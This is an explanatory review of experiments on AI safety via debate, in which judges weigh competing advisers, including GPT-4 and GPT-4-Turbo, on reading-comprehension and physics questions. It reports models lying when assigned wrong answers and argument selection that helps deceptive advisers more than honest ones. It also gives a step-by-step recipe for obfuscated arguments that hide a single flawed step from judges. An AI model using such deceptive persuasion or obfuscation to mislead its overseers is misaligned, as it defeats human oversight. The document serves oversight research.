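Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their results, but competed on a leaderboard. They learned the correct answer after every session.

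The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single adviser who had been randomly assigned an answer to defend. The judge knew which answer it was but not whether it was correct, so refusing to answer questions would have made a dishonest adviser look suspicious.

### What another round is worth

The leaderboard used the score described earlier, log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, which rises with the final probability on the correct answer and falls by 0.05 for each extra round. Going from 80% to 90% on the correct answer raises the first term from −0.32 to −0.15, a gain of about 0.17, so an extra round that produces this increase is worth the 0.05 deduction.

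Another round can be useful even when it lowers the judge's confidence. Suppose a judge at 80% expects the next round to raise that to 90% four times out of five and lower it to 40% otherwise. If those probabilities are accurate, asking for the round improves the expected score by about 0.15 before subtracting the penalty for the extra round, partly because the judge avoids being confidently wrong.

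An extra round adds less to the judge's expected score as the judge becomes more confident. The researchers noted that a judge at 90% would still benefit from a round that raised that confidence by only two percentage points. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a well-calibrated judge can expect a score of about −0.47 at 90% and −0.40 at 92%. Above about 99.4%, even a round that settled the question for certain would raise the expected score by less than the deduction. Debaters' scores depended only on the probability the judge gave to their answer. They had no deduction for extra rounds, because it would have given a losing debater a reason to lose quickly.

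### Better with people arguing, no different with GPT-4

The researchers ran both formats with people arguing and with GPT-4 arguing. The judges were always people.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge correct | Rounds | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

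The difference between the two human conditions is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Judges almost always started close to 50%, so their accuracy came from what they read in the session. The researchers estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong official answer.

Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. If half of the advisers were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones, slightly more often than in debates. In that case, debate's whole advantage came from sessions where a single adviser would have defended the wrong answer. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiments, hearing both sides helped only when the single explanation was wrong.

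Debates lasted 68% as many rounds as consultancies. But two debaters together wrote about 1,320 characters per round, compared with about 1,000 for an adviser, so judges of debates read only about a tenth less text. The difference in quotations was larger, with debates revealing 3.5% of the average story and consultancies 5.8%.

Consultancy looks worse by score than by its 74% accuracy. Its average score was −1.24, while a judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. A judge who claimed 74% confidence every time would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty for rounds. The penalty for four rounds explains at most 0.2 of the gap between −0.83 and −1.24, and the rest is due to overconfidence. Judges were better calibrated in debates, where their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 in consultancies. But when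 debate judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

Judges were about as accurate when GPT-4 debated as when it acted as a single adviser. GPT-4 often repeated quotes, and judges rated it much worse than people at answering an opponent. It was also bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. When judges asked it to summarise the story or discuss the other answer, it often revealed that it was lying.

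Michael and colleagues treat the students as more skilled arguers than GPT-4 and conclude that skill makes debate work better and consultancy work worse. However, neither the rise from 78% to 84% in debate nor the fall from 80% to 74% in consultancy is statistically significant. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill, because its makers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Later experiments with stronger model debaters test the idea better.

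### The same question with and without an opponent

One question used in all four conditions was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the incorrect one is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the human debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. In the third round, the honest debater quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge ended at 99% confidence in the correct answer.

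In the human consultancy, the adviser defended the wrong answer with the same remark about disturbances. The judge asked for the story's opening, its ending, and any evidence an opponent would use. The adviser admitted that the Cubans were arrested and called this a hard case to make, but never mentioned that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After 11 rounds, the judge still suspected that the adviser was hiding something, but chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

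The researchers picked this example because it shows the difference clearly. They also published a consultancy in which the judge caught an omission without an opposing debater's help. In *Muck Man*, convicts can shorten their sentences by becoming "changelings", whose bodies doctors adapt for work on other planets. The adviser claimed that the main benefit of becoming a changeling was superhuman powers. The judge saw from the position numbers on the quotes that the adviser had skipped part of a passage, and insisted on seeing it. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge switched to the correct answer, which was efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but only after nine rounds.

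### Why judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and noted what had gone wrong. A session could have several faults. The table lists the most informative faults.

| Fault | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 52% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
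| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| A side didn't respond to its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |

The researchers argue that the faults in debates are easier to fix than those in consultancies. Requiring judges to wait one more round after the opening, or after changing their minds, would address a third of the debates they got wrong. Better debaters would also overlook less evidence, whereas a more skilled liar in a consultancy would hide it better.

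This is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. Each wrong verdict accounts for about four percentage points, and the largest fault in consultancies by definition can't occur in a debate. The researchers acknowledge that better training would also improve the dishonest debaters, and that their dishonest debaters may have given up too easily. In one of the five human debates they published as a random sample, for example, the debater with the wrong answer offered no argument in the second round and just said that winning would be nice. So debate may look better in this experiment than it would against a determined liar.

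### A small sample from a small group

The percentages imply that judges were right in about 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. The 10-point difference has a 95% range of about zero to 21 points. One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised the *p*-value to about 0.06. The researchers also didn't correct for making several comparisons among the four conditions, but they say they had planned to focus on human debate against human consultancy. A larger sample would have been hard to collect, since each human debate took about two hours of people's time.

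The conditions also ran at different times. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July. By then, some participants had left and others had joined. When the researchers adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained barely significant (*p* = 0.0487). That adjustment can't remove the effect of practice. By the time the group began meeting regularly to review its mistakes, its members had plenty of experience with debates but were still learning to question a lone adviser.

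With so few judges, the 84% accuracy in debates depends heavily on two people. The two best judges, who both co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 human debates they judged. Without those debates, accuracy would have been about 80%. That figure is too pessimistic, because it leaves out the best results from only one side of the comparison. The researchers find the two judges' record encouraging, since it suggests that careful judges can do much better than 84%.

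### Is an adviser who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

Michael and colleagues chose this adviser as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human approval. A model trained that way may mislead people only occasionally, but consultancy makes the dishonesty frequent enough to study. Assigning sides at random also starts judges at 50% in both formats, so their accuracies are comparable.

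The main objection is that this baseline is too easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that the comparison effectively tests whether always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They suggest instead measuring how much a format rewards honesty, which doesn't depend on how often the adviser lies. If judges give an honest speaker's answer a probability of 0.8 and a liar's answer 0.6, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

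The human results still favor debate on a rough version of this measure that uses the share of sessions each side won instead of probabilities. Honest advisers won about 88% of the time and dishonest ones 40%, a difference of 0.79 between the natural logarithms. In debates the figures were 84% and 16%, a difference of 1.66, so the advantage of honesty was about twice as large. With GPT-4 arguing, the difference was larger for a single adviser (1.74) than for debate (1.27), because GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it lied.

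Accuracy is a different matter, and there the adviser's record is decisive. If an adviser is right on a share *p* of questions, and judges behave as they did in the experiment, a single adviser and a debate do equally well when

0.88*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) = 0.84,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.86. People who consult a more reliable adviser than that would lose accuracy by switching to debate. The figure is rough, and judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would also trust it more.

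In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed a harder baseline for debate to beat, in which the adviser chooses its own side. Developers would train the adviser to be as convincing as possible and treat its choice as the answer. If true answers are easier to defend, even a model with bad intentions would get more reward by defending them. Roger argues that this can beat debate. Suppose arguments for true answers are only slightly more convincing on average, and how well any one argument works is mostly luck. A judge who compares two arguments would then pick the right one little more than half the time. An adviser that knows the averages but can't predict the luck would choose the true side every time.

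Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study and posted the reply as julianjm, defended the random assignment as a tool for measurement. Nobody would use a randomly assigned adviser in practice, but if an adviser who chooses freely is usually right, judges can score well just by deferring to it. Michael added that open consultancy is fairly compared with an equally open debate, in which the model first picks the answer it expects to win with. Roger accepted that the random adviser is useful to people trying to improve debate, but not that it is enough for people who want the best way to use an untrusted expert.

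Akbir Khan, who led a later study of debates between language models, questioned Roger's assumption that truth is easier to defend. An expert could give plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational to a layperson, who might accept either one if they heard it alone. In a debate, the judge hears both and has to choose between them. Where falsehoods are more convincing, an adviser who can choose which side to argue will lie every time, while one assigned a side at random will be honest half the time.

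Researchers still use the random adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's accuracy but consultancy with a random adviser did not.

### Quotes without arguments

None of these baselines separates the effect of the arguments from that of the evidence, because Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw only the debaters' quotes. In the 2022 experiments, which included such a condition, people did just as well with the quoted snippets alone as with snippets and arguments.

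The number of quotes can't explain why debate did better, since advisers revealed more of the story than debaters did. Who chose the quotes might explain it. In every debate, someone who knew the story was looking for passages that supported the correct answer, while nobody was doing this when a lone adviser was dishonest. A judge of the *Cool War* question who saw only the line about the planted invoice and the remark about disturbances might have reached the right answer without any argument. But the line about the invoice appeared only in the third round, after the judge had asked for proof that Pashkov framed the Cubans, so the exchange may have brought it out.

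The researchers also did not test two separate cases without replies, which would have been an ordinary argument pair. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes that condition, called "double consultancy", with AI models as debaters and judge. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between a single adviser and a debate. If people respond in the same way, much of debate's advantage over a single adviser comes from hearing the other side, and less comes from rebuttal.

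That makes the lack of replies a less likely explanation for the failure in 2022. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters lied less because the judge could always ask for another round, that the judges' questions made the arguments more useful, and that judges who couldn't open the story had to pay attention to the debate. They made all these changes together, so their results can't show which one mattered. They also tested only short fiction, about which judges had no prior opinions. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) named testing only one subject area as a caveat, and said that researchers at Google DeepMind had found no benefit from debate on science and general-knowledge questions when weaker language models were the judges.

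## Debates written by language models and judged by people

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 argued so poorly that people judged no better after a debate between two copies of it than after a consultancy, in which one copy argued alone. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates helped when they were written by GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version. People were right after 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In further tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

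### How the models argued

Khan and colleagues again used hard QuALITY questions, each with its correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters had the story. Each debate lasted three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to an argument until the next round. The researchers prompted each side to make its case in the first round, attack the other side's case in the second and answer the other side's criticisms in the third. The two sides' prompts differed only in the assigned answer and didn't indicate which answer was correct.

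Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a lone adviser up to 300, so transcripts in both formats had the same limit of 900 words. This rules out the explanation that debates help only because judges get more to read.

A program compared each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Judges saw exact matches in green and other quotations in yellow, and were told to trust only the exact matches. A match proves only that the words appear in the story, so debaters could still quote out of context, as with Si Pond's watch.

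The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of every argument. Another copy of the model, which had not read the story, was shown each version beside a one-line placeholder for the opponent and estimated the probability that the debater's answer was correct. The judge received the version with the highest probability. In one published example, the debater argued that a story's narrator doesn't admire a man who poses as an alien to get a job. One version of the argument scored 99.98% and another 95.4%. The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it works for both the honest and the dishonest debater.

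### Results with people

Khan and colleagues hired 30 people at $35 an hour, trained them on easier questions, and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. They didn't select for accuracy, because anyone supervising a model on questions without known answers couldn't either. In the main test, each judge received 47 questions and never learned whether a verdict was right. The researchers collected 953 judgements.

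Debate and consultancy each came in two versions. In the static version, judges read a finished transcript, which for consultancy showed GPT-4-Turbo questioning the lone adviser. In the interactive version, judges asked their own questions between rounds. The table combines human judges' results from both versions.

| What the judge saw | People correct | GPT-4-Turbo correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
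| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (*p* = 0.001) and the interactive one (*p* = 0.048). The 60% comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so differences in difficulty may account for some of the 28-point gap between it and debate. The gap also reflects whatever judges learned about the story from the quotations.

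Khan and colleagues used only 47 questions in this trial, but they had already run seven smaller trials with other questions, prompts and word limits. People judged static debates with 86% to 92% accuracy throughout, and were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every trial that included both.

The first of those trials used GPT-4 without choosing among 16 versions, so the selection can't explain most of the improvement over Michael and colleagues' experiment, in which people were right after 78% of GPT-4's debates. The prompts may have helped by making the debaters attack each other's arguments. Judges also couldn't stop after one round. Stopping that early was a common problem in the earlier debates.

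Judges were equally accurate in static debates and in interactive ones, where they could ask questions. The researchers found this surprising, because judges can use questions to direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. If the result holds elsewhere, it makes debate much easier to use, because people can read finished transcripts whenever they like.

Judges gave their answers with a confidence between 55% and 95%. In static debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Accuracy across all static debates was 88%, which implies that judges were right on about 77% of the remaining questions. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to more judges.

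Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, also raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a different transcript of a debate on the same question, so combining their verdicts may have cancelled out mistakes by the judges, the debaters or both.

### Why people chose the wrong answer

Judges chose the wrong answer 161 times, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read the transcript for each of these wrong verdicts, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. The table shows the most common causes, and a verdict could have more than one cause.

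| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | – | 74% |
| Honest side chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side didn't answer the opponent properly | 26% | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread the text or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer was only implied in the story | 14% | 4% |
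| Judge believed an adviser who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

In many of these debates, the story contained a passage that proved the correct answer or disproved a claim by the other side, but the honest debater didn't use it and sometimes repeated a quotation it had already used. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, rather than the judges, limited accuracy.

In consultancies, a judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the adviser had none or was hiding some.

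Judges would still reach some wrong verdicts even with better debaters. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quoting, and in some it depended on a large inference from the text. Even debaters who knew the story perfectly could not settle such a question by quoting a single sentence.

### Quotations with and without arguments

The snippets in the 2022 experiments helped judges, and the written arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues also compared quotes with arguments in an appendix, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, least accurate when they could only argue, and in between when they could do both. The order was the same for consultancy. A dishonest debater seems to gain more than an honest one from being able to comment on the evidence.

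The researchers kept the arguments in the main experiment because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read. They didn't test people with quotations alone, so nobody knows whether the 88% would have been higher without the arguments. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Checking quotations helps only if the judge uses the results. At first, the model judges treated unverified quotations the same as verified ones. When Khan and colleagues changed the verification labels on 150 questions, accuracy stayed the same. After they gave the judge stricter instructions, marking the honest side's quotations as unverified lowered accuracy, and marking the dishonest side's as unverified raised it.

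Without any check, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who can't read the real story would have no way to find out. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to debates in which both sides can show verified evidence. They expect other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise attributes debate's advantage in the QuALITY experiments to the passages that the debaters reveal, and notes smaller gains in mathematics, coding and logic. In early experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, with the judge and debaters all having the same information. It did worse on nine of ten standard tests than when it answered directly.

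### How much the truth is worth to a debater

To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues borrowed the Elo rating from chess. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of how often each will win. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

of their debates. The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, which were versions of four language models with different amounts of selection or revision. Each pair argued every question twice and swapped answers in between, so a debater couldn't gain by getting the easier side. The ratings depend only on whom the judge chose. They can therefore be calculated without knowing any correct answers.

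GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 when choosing among 16 versions, and GPT-3.5 had a rating of −60 with the same amount of selection. With a 201-point difference, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates, since 1/(1 + 10^(−201/400)) ≈ 0.76.

The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. The difference between these ratings measures the advantage of defending the correct answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, the two sides are equally skilled, so this difference alone predicts how often the copy defending the correct answer wins. That win rate is also the judge's accuracy.

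The model judge was right after 76% of debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the debater arguing for the correct answer. With this judge, having the correct answer helped a debater about as much as being GPT-4-Turbo instead of GPT-3.5. Human judges were right 88% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of about 346 points.

When both copies of a debater become more persuasive, the judge becomes more accurate only if the rating for correct answers rises more than the rating for incorrect ones. If both ratings rise by 100 points, the difference between them stays the same, and so does accuracy. In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings also had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge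 was more accurate with the higher-rated debaters.

The reverse was true of lone advisers. They won more often when the researchers chose from more versions of each argument, but those arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for the truth, so selection mainly improves their deceptive arguments.

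Some of this decline is inevitable because the adviser's side is assigned at random, so an adviser who always persuaded the judge would bring the judge's accuracy down to 50%. Debate has no such limit, because the judge must reject one side, however persuasive both become.

### Whether this holds for people

All the tournament results, including the Elo ratings, come from model judges. Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60). People were less accurate with these debates than in any of the trials with GPT-4. Both models were also much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as lone advisers. So far, these findings agree with the results from model judges.

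But people judged the two weaker models' debates with about equal accuracy, although those models' ratings were 139 points apart. Their accuracy differed greatly between GPT-4-Turbo's debates and Claude 2.1's, although Claude 2.1 was rated only 62 points lower. The researchers conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

Another sign that the choice of judge matters is that stronger selection improved accuracy less when the model selecting the arguments was not the judge. The debates that people read had the same mismatch, because GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments according to its own preferences. No one in this experiment selected or trained debaters to persuade people. People might have weaknesses that such debaters would learn to exploit.

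The advantage of arguing for the correct answer may also be partly due to how companies train their models. Debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded, even when told not to, which made the judge's task too easy. Khan and colleagues revised the prompts to reduce this. They recommend improving debaters' Elo ratings instead of the judge's accuracy, because concessions raise accuracy without improving the method.

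*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending positions they already held, though arguing for the opposite position could lead them to write more elaborate and higher-quality arguments. Before relying on the correct side's advantage in debate, a supervisor would want to know whether it holds when a model has false beliefs or no inclination to be honest. Khan and colleagues say they don't know whether debate will work with deceptive models.

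### Out-persuading world champions

The models in these debates were weak persuaders by current standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reported four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first two, people rated a policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

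The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the later experiments, moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with a neutral chat. The next table shows how much less the others moved opinions.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
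| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI wins by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

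People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether people thought the persuader had lied (*r* = 0.05).

The explanation is plausible but not certain. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not help a judge who gives a verdict straight after reading.

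### What this means for equal word limits

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same number of words, so neither could win by writing more. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a restricted AI suggest that such a limit can matter a great deal when one side writes much faster than the other. It would also matter when a person defends one answer and a model defends the other.

Equal word limits don't by themselves favour the truth. A dishonest debater can fit as many claims into 150 words as an honest one, and can be just as persuasive to readers who are swayed by the number of claims and can't tell which are accurate. The honest debater's advantage has to come from verified quotations and from pointing out the other side's false claims, and people in the persuasion experiments had neither of these to help them.

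A very tight word limit could hurt the honest side, because a false claim may take one sentence to make and three to refute. In one trial, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Judges' accuracy in static debates stayed within the range found in the other trials, so there is no sign of a large effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limited a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to 100 words per turn, and the debates still made people more accurate.

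### What this means for a lone adviser

Khan and colleagues' consultancy results probably understate how far a current model could mislead someone who hears no other side, because their models were weaker than today's and had a 300-word limit that real chatbots don't have. Hackenburg and colleagues studied political opinions, though, and people may think more critically about a question with a correct answer.

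Jones and colleagues used factual questions and found that people need outside help to recognise a bad adviser. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently correct AI adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the correct adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. In the first experiment, even with feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of people on the fifth question, which they had been unsure about.

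Khan and colleagues' judges received no feedback during the main test, and neither would anyone supervising a model on questions that nobody can yet answer. Without feedback, a judge can't learn from an adviser's record, but an opponent can partly make up for this by pointing out an error before the judge decides.

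## Debates on physics problems, where no quotation settles the matter

A debater who has read a story can expose a lie by quoting the right sentence, such as the one about the stolen invoice in *The Cool War*. Quotation doesn't settle a debate about a physics problem, because the judge can already read the whole problem but doesn't understand it well enough to solve it. In 2019, a team at OpenAI began running debates between people on problems like this. They added rules that stopped one dishonest tactic after another, but eventually found one they couldn't stop.

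In early work described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tried questions about texts, with the judge seeing only limited quotations, but preferred physics because it involves concepts that confuse laypeople. Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.

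The researchers wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what a slinky did but none of the researchers could explain why.

At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and the researchers planned to show the transcripts to crowdworkers. They worried that crowdworkers would rush, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them. The researchers then set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading. They stopped measuring small differences between conditions and looked for ways that a dishonest debater could win.

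The researchers mostly debated among themselves and with contractors. Their two reports show which tactics can work, but neither gives accuracy figures, so it is unclear how often those tactics fool a judge.

### A rule for each tactic

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters could avoid questions. For example, an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The opponent pretended not to understand what "the density varying" meant and asked a different question.

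Barnes and colleagues therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both sides make a few short claims and object to each other's, and the next round is about just one disputed objection. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. In their demonstration, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, and then to those between 5 and 10. The judge only has to see that 7 is the single prime in that range.

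Narrowing the dispute made ambiguous words more useful to a dishonest debater. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub needn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

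The solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has no record of which step is now being challenged, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If its answers are inconsistent, the questioner can show them to the judge. An AI model can be copied this way but a person can't, so debates between people needed a substitute. One was to replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. Another was to question a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

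The table lists the main tactics and rules, including some from the later report, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020).

| Dishonest tactic | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding questions about weak points | Each round covers one disputed claim |
| Leaving the honest side with time only to react | Both sides make their case and object at the same time |
| Using one phrase in two senses | Cross-examination |
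| Making true claims that mislead when combined | Either side can make the next round about what the claims imply |
| Raising the same question forever | Choosing the next claim costs points |
| Overstating probabilities | A score that penalises false certainty |

The last rule matters because honest debaters are often uncertain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater reports 98% while the dishonest one reports 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. If each debater's score is instead the natural logarithm of that probability, the honest debater does better on average, scoring about −0.10 against −0.18.

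Barnes and Christiano also screened the judges after getting poor verdicts from online workers. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful readers who still needed help with the physics.

### An error that neither side can find

The tactic that still worked under all these rules first appeared in a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, with Barnes arguing both sides. The honest case was that both jets must go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest case used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

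Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. It is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. They also give a recipe for making one. To defend a false claim *F*, choose a related statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true. Then argue that

1. *A* is true, and
2. if *A* is true, *F* is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false, the second if *A* is true and the first if it isn't. Someone who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which step to attack. The debater then defends each step in the same way, with another uncertain statement. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 steps, only one of which is false. In a real debate, each statement should also sound like something an honest debater would say. As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions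 they studied.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one flaw. A judge who can inspect one step at random finds the flaw 1% of the time. Normally the honest debater would direct the judge to the flaw, but here the debater knows only that the conclusion is false, and also has a 1% chance of guessing the right step. The judge will almost certainly inspect a sound step. If the judge thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound, this should raise that to only 50.25%. To catch the flaw 90% of the time, the judge would have to inspect 90 steps, nearly the whole argument.

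The 2018 debate proposal assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Its proof gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so they could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate between realistic debaters can verify only arguments that are short enough to search or that stay correct unless many steps fail.

### Why "it must be wrong somewhere" is not enough

The honest debater can still tell the judge that the opponent's argument must contain a mistake. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge may not be able to distinguish the two cases.

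Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number that is easy to prove composite (not prime) but extremely hard to factor. The honest debater cites a test showing that it is composite and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater replies that the proof of the test must also be wrong somewhere.

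In this example, the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding a factor, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to defeat debate. They think honest and dishonest physics arguments are harder to tell apart, because the honest ones are long too. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 steps are right is 37%.

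One reader suggested starting a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The researchers replied that an expert's suspicion may come from experience, such as a feeling that a certain approach makes physics problems messy, and so be hard to justify to a layperson. They also said they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so a better physicist might be able to refute some of the arguments.

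The reading experiments hardly test obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater there can search the story for a sentence that contradicts the opponent. To rebut an obfuscated argument, the debater has to point to the flawed step, and skill at arguing is not enough to find it.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described avoiding obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. The main theoretical answer is the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw.

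The first debater, called the prover, answers the question and divides the argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability seems wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover was right about the direction of that error.

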